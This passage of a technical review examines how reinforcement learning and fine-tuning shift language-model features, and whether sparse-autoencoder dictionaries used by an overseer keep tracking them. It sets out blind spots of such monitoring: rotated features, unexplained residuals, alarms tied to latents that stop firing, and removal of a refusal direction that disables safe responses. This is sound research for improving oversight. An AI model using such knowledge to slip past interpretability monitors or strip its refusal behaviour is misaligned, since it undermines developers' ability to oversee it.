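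Training left 36% and 38% of the weights unchanged in two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at least one of which was trained for over 3,000 steps. In three other models trained from the same starting model, 46–54% of the weights were unchanged. Longer training seems to change more weights, though the strongest directions still turned little in the long training run that Zhu and colleagues examined. They found the same stability in agents trained to search the web, write software and shop online.

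Agents trained from scratch have fared worse. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learned Atari games and simulated movement with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. As an agent improved, its data changed, and its activations could collapse into fewer directions until its performance collapsed too. Clipping did not prevent this and became less effective as the collapse progressed. Pretrained language models may be safer because they start with a broad set of features and need only modest changes. Zhu and colleagues likewise attribute the pattern of updates to structure from pretraining, which a randomly initialised network lacks.

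Stable weights do not guarantee stable features. The strongest directions of a weight matrix are not the model's features, and a rare feature may depend mostly on the weaker directions, which are the ones the updates change.

### Whole activations

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One model learned by reinforcement learning from its own answers. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, one with long "thinking" sections and the other without. They then fed prompts to each model, reduced the activations at every layer to their two main directions of variation, and measured how far the average had moved from the base model's.

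| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| Supervised, without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Supervised, with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

On mathematics, reinforcement learning shifted the activations less than half as far as supervised fine-tuning did. On non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, it shifted them by almost the same amount as the supervised model with thinking. Yet one model's score on these tasks rose, while the other's fell by more than half. The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on performance. The measure is also only an average along two directions, so a feature active on few tokens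 would hardly affect it.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether random Wikipedia paragraphs whose activations were close to one another before training stayed close afterwards. A score of 1 means that these relations did not change. Reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised fine-tuning 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar gap on a fixed set of neutral prompts, where reinforcement learning moved the residual stream six or seven times less than full fine-tuning but reached a higher task score.

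Other work tracks individual concepts without a dictionary of features. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures the distance between a model's average activation on prompts that involve a concept and its average on prompts that do not. After Qwen2.5-3B had trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 0.87 to 0.92 of its original value, depending on the training settings. Across models, changes in these distances broadly paralleled changes in behaviour. This method can only track concepts that researchers choose in advance, whereas crosscoder studies compare the two kinds of training across a whole dictionary.

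### Same outputs, rotated features

As noted earlier, one can rotate a model's whole residual stream without changing its behaviour, so small changes in its outputs do not imply small changes in its features. If an orthogonal matrix R gives the rotation, the following changes to the weights replace every activation x with Rx:

- Multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and rotate the token embeddings in the same way.
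- Multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right.

A layer that used to compute Wx now computes (WRᵀ)(Rx). Since RᵀR is the identity, the result is still Wx. The rotation is also compatible with normalisation in most current models, because they divide the activation by its size, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and one can first merge the learned scale of each dimension into the next matrix. The new model gives the same probabilities for every text, so its KL divergence from the old one is zero.

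The old dictionary nevertheless fails. A latent with direction d should now look for Rd. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between d and Rd is typically about 0.016 in size, so the latent registers almost nothing of its feature. Several of the measures above would miss the change as well:

| Measure | Would it reveal the rotation? |
|---|---|
| KL divergence between outputs | No |
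| Singular values of the weights | No |
| Whether the same passages stay close together | No |
| Distance between a concept's two averages | No |
| Share of weights unchanged | Yes |
| Turning of the strongest weight directions | Yes |
| Cosine between old and new activations on the same text | Yes |

The score of 0.94 is therefore compatible with any amount of rotation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses the last measure in the table to compare checkpoints, on the grounds that GRPO does not guarantee that a direction found before training stays fixed.

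A large rotation of the whole stream is very unlikely. It would change nearly every weight by an amount comparable to the weight itself and turn the strongest directions in every layer, but Zhu and colleagues found that many weights didn't change and those directions turned little. It would also have made the dictionary that Du and colleagues applied throughout a reinforcement learning run fail outright, but the dictionary's FVU rose only slightly. These findings don't rule out smaller rotations, in which a few features turn and the layers that read them adjust.

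There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training favours pure rotations. A pure rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction of weight space. This holds for each prompt separately, so random sampling of prompts doesn't push the model that way either. Plain gradient descent with very small steps would therefore never move the model along a pure rotation.

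AdamW can move a model along directions in which the loss is flat, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (3, 1), and the loss is flat along the perpendicular direction, (1, −3). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the model moves along (1, 1). Part of that movement is along the flat direction, and nothing in the loss pulls the model back. How far the model drifts this way over a long run has to be measured.

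In supervised fine-tuning, the space that activations occupy does rotate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports that the angle of rotation grew throughout training in several models of about 1 billion parameters, and that it grew fastest in the first steps in the model examined most closely. At the same training loss, the angle was larger in models trained with higher learning rates, so models that do equally well on a task can differ in how much they have changed internally. If reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, a dictionary would lose accuracy fastest near the start of a run, and a developer who raised the learning rate would need to check the dictionary more often.

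## Studies that hold one dictionary fixed through training

Applying one frozen dictionary to every checkpoint can show some of the features that change during training. Weights, outputs and whole activations cannot show this. Because the dictionary is fixed, any change in a latent's value must come from the model or the text. But the dictionary can describe a change only with the directions it already has, so the results depend heavily on whether researchers fit it to activations from before training or included some from later checkpoints.

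### Fixed-SAE Track

Du and colleagues included later checkpoints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved the model every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and stood in the required wrapper (answer tags or a LaTeX box), and 0 otherwise. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, works as follows:

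1. Run prompts through all 13 checkpoints and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt.
2. Pool these activations, subtract their mean and divide by their root-mean-square size.
3. Fit one TopK SAE to the pool, with 12,288 latents, of which 32 are active at a time.
4. Freeze the SAE and encode every checkpoint with it.

The drift of latent f is the change in its mean value over the prompts, from the starting model to the final checkpoint T:

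Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

This measures change of use. All checkpoints process the same prompts, so differences in the text cannot produce drift.

At layer 27 of the 28-layer model, the change was gradual and mostly confined to about ten latents. About 28% of the active latents turned over, while FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. If the turnover is an average over tokens, training replaced about 5 of the 32 latents active on each token. Around 86% of the total amplification came in the first 50 steps, but the study has no checkpoints between the start of training and step 50.

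The researchers fitted a separate pooled dictionary at each of five layers. The largest drift of any latent was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27.

They labelled the latents that changed most according to the generated tokens on which each was most active. The latents that rose responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. Those that fell responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting prose. Formatting latents also rose in the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the rank correlation between the drifts averaged 0.42, so the algorithms changed partly the same latents. The overlap was greater among the latents they suppressed than among those they amplified.

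### Formatting and reasoning

A model can earn more reward by learning to put its answers in the wrapper, even if its mathematics does not improve. Du and colleagues therefore scored answers in three ways. The strict score, like the reward, requires a correct answer in the wrapper. The lenient score requires only a correct answer, in any format. The third score is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, correct or not.

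They then steered the starting model with the amplified latents at layer 27, using several strengths α.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Moderate steering reproduced the effect of training, stronger steering wrecked the model's output, and steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. This is good evidence that the amplified latents control the format.

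The study is much weaker evidence about reasoning. The paper's confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems. On the lenient score, the starting model solved 33 of them, the trained model 37 and the steered model 40. Differences this small could easily be chance. But the number of answers with a wrapper rose from 11 to 64 with training and to 72 with steering.

Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of the training gain, but these scores do not match that figure. Steering raised the strict score by 0.142 and training raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain.

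Other experiments in the paper support the view that short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers picked 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong with its most likely answer and the trained model got right. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, every problem had at least one correct answer. In another test, putting worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the base model's score on the grade-school problems from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, the examples raised the score from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 0.614.

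Longer training may bring further gains. The learning rate had decayed towards the end of the 600 steps, so the researchers restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. The final model used the wrapper in 98% of its answers and scored 0.408 on both the strict and lenient measures. The starting model's lenient score in this comparison was 0.300. If the test again had 120 problems, the final model solved 49 and the starting model 36, which suggests that reasoning improved but does not establish it.

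The paper doesn't report turnover or FVU for this longer run, so the evidence for small drift comes from a run in which the model mainly learned how to present its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 17 times as many steps and became much better at mathematics.

### Limits of the pooled dictionary

The dictionary leaves more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained at every checkpoint, and changes in the unexplained part do not affect any latent. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) stayed steady, so the dictionary did not get much worse during training, but it described the model only roughly from the start.

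Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt may also partly explain why drift appeared mainly in late layers and in formatting latents. The model has not yet written anything at that point, and its late-layer activations largely serve to predict the first token of the answer.

Du and colleagues found a change that this measure misses. They identified a set of arithmetic latents that stayed active as the trained model wrote an answer but faded in the starting model. Removing these latents from the trained model cut its lenient score on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting latents changed it by no more than 0.008. To track changes in reasoning, an overseer would have to measure drift over whole answers.

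The drift sizes are also hard to interpret. In the comparison of layers, the largest drift at layer 27 is 0.060. In a comparison of training runs, latent 4,974 drifts by 0.47 in one GRPO run and 0.81 in another, apparently by the same definition. The layer comparison used separate dictionaries, which may have had different scales, but the paper does not explain the gap. The pattern across layers may still hold, but these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that drift is small.

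A pooled dictionary can also hide changes of direction. Suppose training rotates a feature by 30 degrees and the pool contains the old and new directions equally often. The SAE can reconstruct both fairly well with one latent halfway between them. That latent registers cos 15°, or about 0.97, of the feature's strength both before and after training, so its measured drift is zero. If the SAE instead learns a latent for each direction, the rotation looks as if one concept faded and another grew.

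Which latents appear to change also depends on the dictionary. When several kinds of SAE were fitted to a shared pool, the most amplified directions in the sparse ones had a cosine of only about 0.30 with their best matches, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, which is too large to call two latents the same feature, so the general finding about formatting is safer than any claim about a particular latent.

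New features are the hardest case for a fixed dictionary. A pooled dictionary may contain them, because it is fitted partly on activations from later checkpoints. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, with features known by construction, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it. The 28% turnover can't settle the question, because a latent that becomes active may represent something the starting model already represents on other prompts.

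The method also needs checkpoints from later in training before it can start, so developers can use it to analyze a finished run but not to monitor one in progress. They could pool the checkpoints saved so far and refit the dictionary as new ones arrive, but the dictionary would then no longer be fixed.

### Dictionaries fitted to different checkpoints

An experiment with a vision-language model gives some idea of how much it matters which checkpoints are used to fit an SAE. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on visual reasoning with GRPO for 200 steps. To find out whether the model still distinguished stock phrases such as "identify the object" from statements about the image, they fitted matched SAEs to activations from step 0, step 200 and an equal mixture of the two, then applied each SAE to both checkpoints.

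Reconstruction quality in the table is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction. Precision is the share of strong activations of "stock phrase" latents that fall on stock phrases. Separation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the latents' values differ between stock phrases and statements about the image.

| SAE fitted to | Reconstruction, step 0 | Reconstruction, step 200 | Change in precision | Change in separation |
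|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.987 | 0.971 | −0.244 | −0.028 |
| Step 200 | 0.949 | 0.988 | −0.117 | −0.023 |
| Both | 0.973 | 0.971 | −0.077 | −0.024 |

All three dictionaries show the same kind of change, so the change is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. The change in separation is also about the same size with all three, but the change in precision is three times as large with the step-0 dictionary as with the pooled one.

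An outdated dictionary does not fully explain this. The step-0 dictionary fits the later model less well and might exaggerate the loss of precision, while the step-200 dictionary fits the earlier model less well and might understate it. If fit were the full explanation, the change measured with the pooled dictionary should fall between the other two, but it is the smallest. This could be because the pooled dictionary's latents settled between old and new directions, or it could be chance, since SAEs differ from one fit to the next. Either way, the small drift that Du and colleagues found with a pooled dictionary might have looked larger with a dictionary fitted to the starting model.

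The cosine scores make the reconstructions look more accurate than they are. A cosine of 0.987 leaves about 2.6% of an activation's squared length unexplained, and 0.971 leaves about 5.7%. The step-0 dictionary's error therefore roughly doubled in 200 steps.

Even so, some of the dictionary's latents still worked. Mao and colleagues weakened the old "stock phrase" latents in the step-200 model, and people judged the answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. On visual reasoning, the share of answers properly grounded in the image was 13.8 percentage points higher than after weakening random latents. On a safety dataset, the advantage was only 2.5 points.

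The step-200 dictionary did worse on the earlier model than the step-0 dictionary did on the later one. A later dictionary can fail more severely on earlier models in pretraining, where a model changes much more. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the matrix that turns the final activation of Pythia-160M into token scores. A dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Dictionaries fitted across checkpoints reconstructed both early and late ones, but they used separate encoder and decoder parameters for each checkpoint, so their directions were not fixed.

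### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

A dictionary fitted before training can be used on a live run, because it needs nothing from later checkpoints. Galichin and colleagues tested how well such dictionaries work on chat models, which developers make from base models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They studied six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths each. For every base model and depth they fitted a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents to 2 billion tokens of web-style text, then measured FVU in three settings:

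- The base model on web-style text, the conditions under which they had fitted the SAE.
- The base model on chat conversations, where only the text changes.
- The chat model on the same kind of conversations, where the model changes as well.

Changing the text raised FVU by about 5%, and changing the model added another 2–3%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The old dictionaries were about 9% worse than SAEs fitted directly to the chat models. That gap may understate the benefit of refitting, because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens. Kissane and colleagues had already found that base dictionaries usually transfer and that a short refit can repair them.

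For Qwen2.5 the dictionaries barely deteriorated. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the base versions had already seen many conversations in pretraining. There is another possible explanation, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, make plausible. In many models, a few enormous values cause most of the variance to lie along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

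FVU = w · FVU(main direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(everything else)

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so when w, the share of variance along that direction, is close to 1, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is close to 0 however poorly they reconstruct the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, where w was about 0.999, an SAE explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

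Galichin and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, which often carry such values. This would probably not have helped in Qwen2.5-7B, because w was still 0.997 after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. At that value, if the error outside the main direction rose from 20% to 30%, total FVU would rise only from 0.0006 to 0.0009. A dictionary could therefore get much worse on Qwen2.5 without a visible change in FVU.

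### Old features or new ones?

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses. They ran the base and chat models on the same text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 12.7% to 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the SAE latents active in either model were active in both. They also divided the SAE's reconstruction error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and they take a value below 1 as a sign that the dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model.

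That test is too easy to pass. Suppose the base activation is c + a and the chat activation is c + b, where a and b are perpendicular and equally long, and b is a new feature absent from the dictionary. The squared distance between the activations is twice the squared length of b. If the SAE reconstructs c perfectly but misses b, its squared error is the squared length of b, and the ratio of error to distance is 0.5. So the ratios found are compatible with a dictionary that misses the new feature entirely.

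Their case study of refusal is stronger because it tests behaviour. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a direction that controls refusal. The researchers looked for the 64 latents of the base dictionary that responded most selectively to harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 latents were in both groups. They then approximated the refusal direction with each group:

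| Latents selected in | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses after removing the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% |

Removing the approximation of the refusal direction built from the chat model's latents disabled refusal about as well as removing the true direction. Adding this approximation to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the one built from the base model's latents. Latents in the old dictionary can therefore control a safety behaviour that the base model lacks. Their old labels might not reflect this, because many latents became selective for harmful requests only in the chat model.

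The result does not rule out a new feature. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for only 26% of the squared length of the refusal direction. The rest could be other latents in the dictionary or something the dictionary lacks. The chat model also received its usual prompt template while the base model did not, so some of the change in selected latents may come from the template rather than from training. Because the chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the study cannot separate their effects.

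### Stable activations and diverging latents

Chopra found a much larger change in latents with another frozen dictionary. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks by supervised learning, then used public SAEs fitted to the model before this fine-tuning to compare activations on the same test examples before and after.

The effect was largest at layer 22, after training on 2,000 examples for a task:

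| Task | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for logical inference, but the conclusion is the same with either number. Much of the change came early. After 400 examples of logical inference, the cosine of the latents had already fallen to 0.740. In the fourth task, calling software tools, the cosine fell to 0.873 after only 50 examples.

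Both columns can be correct if most of an activation is a large component that training leaves alone. Suppose that this component accounts for 91% of the squared length, and that the other 9% changes until its cosine with its old value is 0.557. The cosine of the whole activation is then

0.91 + 0.09 × 0.557 = 0.96

The SAE subtracts its offset before encoding, so a component shared by all activations can keep their cosine similarity high while having little effect on the latents. In that case, a real change is visible in the latents but not in the cosine similarity of the activations.

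The SAE may also be magnifying a trivial change. The largest dictionary in the study has 262,144 directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions, so many latents have close neighbours. If an activation turns by 16 degrees, from one latent's direction to a neighbour's, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.96. But if only the nearest latent is active each time, the cosine between the old and new vectors of latent activations is 0. Thresholds have a similar effect. If a latent is active only when its input reaches 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.99 switches it off.

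Chopra found the same pattern in dictionaries a quarter and a sixteenth of the size, whose latents should have fewer close neighbours. This makes it less likely that the pattern is purely an artefact, but does not rule it out. A good control would add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the latents' cosine similarity falls. Chopra reports neither this control nor the SAE's reconstruction error after fine-tuning.

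Its claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has less support. The claim is based on 30 latents that switched on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the study took ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so it found only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the cosine of the latents, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

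These results are compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, since a dictionary can reconstruct a changed model well with a different selection of latents. It can even do so with fewer latents than usual. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B after zeroing the half of the model's weights that were closest to zero. FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.077, which still looks good, but the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5. An alarm that relied on one of the latents that no longer activated would have failed.

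### What the dictionary leaves out

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* shows that the residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, can contain clear traces of training. The study split each activation into reconstruction and residual and trained a separate detector on each to tell whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, but the residual restored much of the lost signal. The residual was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. Document length, word use and activation size did not explain the difference.

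The study shows that fine-tuning can leave its clearest trace outside the latents. However, it concerns memorised documents, not behaviour learned by reinforcement learning, and a detector may combine many faint signals that do not form a feature. An overseer who reads only the latents would miss such a trace, and the dictionary of Du and colleagues leaves more than half of the variance in the residual. With labelled examples, the overseer could also train a detector on the residual, which would work for a known problem but wouldn't identify an unexpected new feature.

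The residual also may not consist mainly of missing features. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) studied the part of the error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. This part contained fewer unlearned features than the rest of the error, and SAEs trained on it did worse. It still caused a proportionate share of the damage to the model's performance when reconstructions replaced its activations. Adding latents to an old dictionary would therefore recover only some of what the dictionary misses.

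## Studies that refit the dictionary at each checkpoint

A frozen dictionary can't follow a feature whose direction changes or add an entry for a new feature. Refitting the dictionary at every checkpoint removes both limits but makes changes harder to interpret, because a latent may have moved because the model's feature moved or only because the new fit came out differently. The value of a refitting study depends on how well it distinguishes these two causes.

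### SAE-Track

SAE-Track, a method from Xu and colleagues, fits the first checkpoint's SAE from random weights and starts each later SAE from the one before, so the later fits take much less compute. This warm start also lets researchers follow a latent across checkpoints by its number, because latent 500 in each later SAE begins as latent 500 from the previous one.

The SAE-Track study covered the pretraining of Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and of two replications of GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, the model studied most closely, some latents responded to a single token such as "century" from the start, while many others responded to noise. Latents for broader concepts formed later, such as one for user authentication that responded to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". Some latents changed meaning during training. One responded at first to "firm" both as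 an adjective and as a word for a company. By the end of training it responded only to the company sense, so a label written early on would have been wrong.

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that most activated a latent at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the activations for those passages and subtracted the average for unrelated passages. For most concept latents, this difference rose gradually.

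They also compared each latent's direction with its final direction. Most directions turned considerably during training, and many kept turning after the latent's meaning had settled. If the model's features also behave this way, an overseer's dictionary could have outdated directions even when its labels are still correct.

A latent's cosine with its final direction can rise across checkpoints even if the model's features don't move, because refitting the dictionary can itself turn the latent. Suppose the model never changes, but each refit turns every latent about 11 degrees in a random direction, so that its cosine with its previous direction is 0.98. The cosine between directions m refits apart is then about 0.98^m. A latent's cosine with its final direction would therefore rise from 0.36 at fifty refits before the end to 0.82 at ten and 0.98 at one.

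Xu and colleagues tested whether early latents might use up the dictionary's capacity and leave none for later features. They started from the final SAE, refitted it backwards through the checkpoints and found a similar pattern. But the backward chain also consists of refits, so it doesn't show how much movement refitting causes. They acknowledge that two SAEs trained on the same activations can diverge. The best evidence in their results that refitting doesn't account for all the movement is that directions barely moved near the end of training, when the model was also changing slowly. Refits at that stage evidently added little movement, though earlier ones may have added more.

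### Births and deaths of latents

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoided warm starts. They fitted a new SAE at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers per model. Latent numbers in separate SAEs do not correspond, so the researchers matched latents by what they respond to. They ran consecutive checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens, correlated the values of every latent in one SAE with those of every latent in the next, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This procedure is called Hungarian matching. They then applied these rules:

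- A latent is alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which is 100 of the 20,000.
- It survives to the next checkpoint if its partner there correlates with it at 0.5 or more.
- It is born if it is alive and has no such partner at the previous checkpoint.
- It dies if it has no such partner at the next one.
- It is a persistent carrier if its chain of matches is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

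The birth rate per training step fell about fortyfold in the first 1% of training and about tenfold over the rest. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents with the broadest activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. The smaller model had 51 persistent carriers, of which 37 were already present at step 1,000. The larger model had 49, of which 29 were already present at that step.

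Removing all the carriers at once raised Pythia-160M's loss by 0.90 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Removing a similar number of comparable latents with shorter histories raised the loss by 0.57 nats, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The difference is clearer in Pythia-410M, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.52 nats and removing the comparison latents raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M, nearly all the increase came from 19 carriers without clear labels, many of which responded to broken characters and fragments of text. Removing the 32 carriers with good labels had almost no effect.

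Like SAE-Track, this study found that a feature's meaning settles before its direction. At step 1,000 the carriers already responded to much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the final SAE raised the loss in Pythia-160M by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers altogether. The researchers predict that fine-tuning also changes features' directions but not their functions, though they have not tested this.

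The individual births and deaths are less reliable than the broad pattern. In Pythia-160M, each SAE had about 49,000 latents but trained on only 256,000 activations (4,000 steps with batches of 64). At the final checkpoint, only 2,408 latents were alive across the four layers, about 1.2% of the total. The rule for counting a latent as alive also excludes rare features, including many that an overseer would care about.

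The unequal gaps between checkpoints also exaggerate the slowdown. The first gap is 1,000 steps and the second is 9,000, so if refitting alone produced the same number of false births each time, the rate per step would still fall ninefold. But the paper's count of births, weighted by the number of tokens on which each new latent was active, also fell about eightfold between those two gaps in Pythia-160M, so the slowdown is not only an artefact.

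When the researchers repeated the analysis with other random starting points, the number of carriers changed by at most 12%. But two dictionaries can have the same number of carriers even if the carriers themselves differ. A stricter control would be to fit two SAEs to the same checkpoint and count the births and deaths between them, which would all be false because the model hasn't changed.

### The null step

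*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for a paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*, provides such a control for warm-started dictionaries. The researchers fine-tuned a small model with 896-dimensional activations and took those activations from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They compared five chains of checkpoints:

| Training | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
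| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 |
| PPO, flexible setting | 8 |
| PPO, strict setting | 6 |
| PPO, high-KL setting | 3 |
| PPO, shuffled labels | 3 |

The four PPO chains use reinforcement learning. In the chain with shuffled labels, the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right, so this chain shows how far PPO moves features without useful feedback. The researchers fitted a separate SAE at each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 23 for all 28 checkpoints, which gave 112 dictionaries.

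The control, called a null step, trains the base model's SAE again, with the same recipe, on activations from the same model. The model has not changed, so any movement of the latents comes from refitting. The researchers compare this movement with the movement between dictionaries fitted to successive fine-tuning checkpoints.

At layer 18, refitting accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift in JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold. After an adjustment for frozen latents, the share was 91.3%. Both figures come from the cosines between a latent's directions before and after each refit, together with the share of dead latents. The natural reading is

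share = (1 − c_null) / (1 − c_real)

where c_null is the average cosine in the control and c_real the average on the fine-tuned checkpoints. If c_real were 0.80 and c_null 0.81, for example, the share would be 0.19/0.20, or 95%. Frozen latents matter because a latent that never activates keeps its direction. Its cosine of 1 makes the average drift look smaller, and the number of such latents can differ between the control and the real chain.

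A share of 95% is strong evidence that most of the measured movement did not come from fine-tuning, but the features may still have moved. If refitting turns a latent by one angle and the model's own change turns it by another in an unrelated direction, the cosines multiply, so the cosine due to the model alone is c_real / c_null. With a c_real of 0.80, the raw share implies that the model turned its features by about 9 degrees per step, and the adjusted share implies about 12 degrees. Seven turns of 12 degrees in random directions would add up to about 31 degrees, enough to matter for an alarm or for steering. With a c_real of 0.98, the same adjusted share would imply only about 3 degrees per step, so readers need the cosines to interpret the share.

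An average can also hide large changes in a few latents, which an overseer would want to identify. The released layer-18 dictionaries have 7,168 latents. In the example with a c_real of 0.80, the model's whole contribution could come from about 170 latents that turned by 60 degrees while the others did not turn.

Repeating the fits with different random seeds can help identify features that the model really turned, because their latents should move the same way across seeds, whereas movement caused by refitting should vary. The release includes data for this test at layer 18, with four runs through the real checkpoints and four through the frozen model, each seven refits long. It also includes null runs of the same length at all four layers, with three seeds per layer, which can show whether movement caused by refitting keeps accumulating or levels off.

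The researchers repeated the fitting of the SAEs but not the fine-tuning, so every real chain for a given kind of training follows the same sequence of checkpoints. They also studied only one small model, and they drew no conclusions from layer 23 because no SAE reconstructed it acceptably. Du and colleagues found the most drift in the last layers of their model, so fine-tuning may have changed the features most in the excluded layer.

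Du and colleagues never refitted their dictionary, so their results do not have this problem. But the null step suggests a drawback to adaptive feature discovery. If one refit moves the latents more than the training between two checkpoints does, refitting at every checkpoint could make the dictionary's labels outdated faster than leaving it unchanged.

### Why refitting moves a dictionary

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the random initialization. It counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning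 they recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did much less damage to reconstruction. Yet as a group, they covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE. This can happen when several features lie in one plane, because any two directions that span the plane can describe them, and each SAE may learn a different pair. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, the latents for those 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, while the latents for the other 80 recurred almost every time.

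For such features, comparing the plane between checkpoints makes more sense than comparing the individual latents. Latents can be unstable even when their labels are plausible. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but automatic labelling could still give them high scores.

A warm start avoids some of this variation because the new fit begins from an existing solution. But if the latents can rotate within a plane without affecting reconstruction, the loss does not constrain their orientation in that plane, and further training can move them.

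The old dictionary may also not have finished training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu fitted SAEs to a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between SAEs with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average cosine between a latent and its closest match reached 0.73. If a developer stops training when reconstruction levels off and later resumes it on the same model, the latents may move only because the first run was too short.

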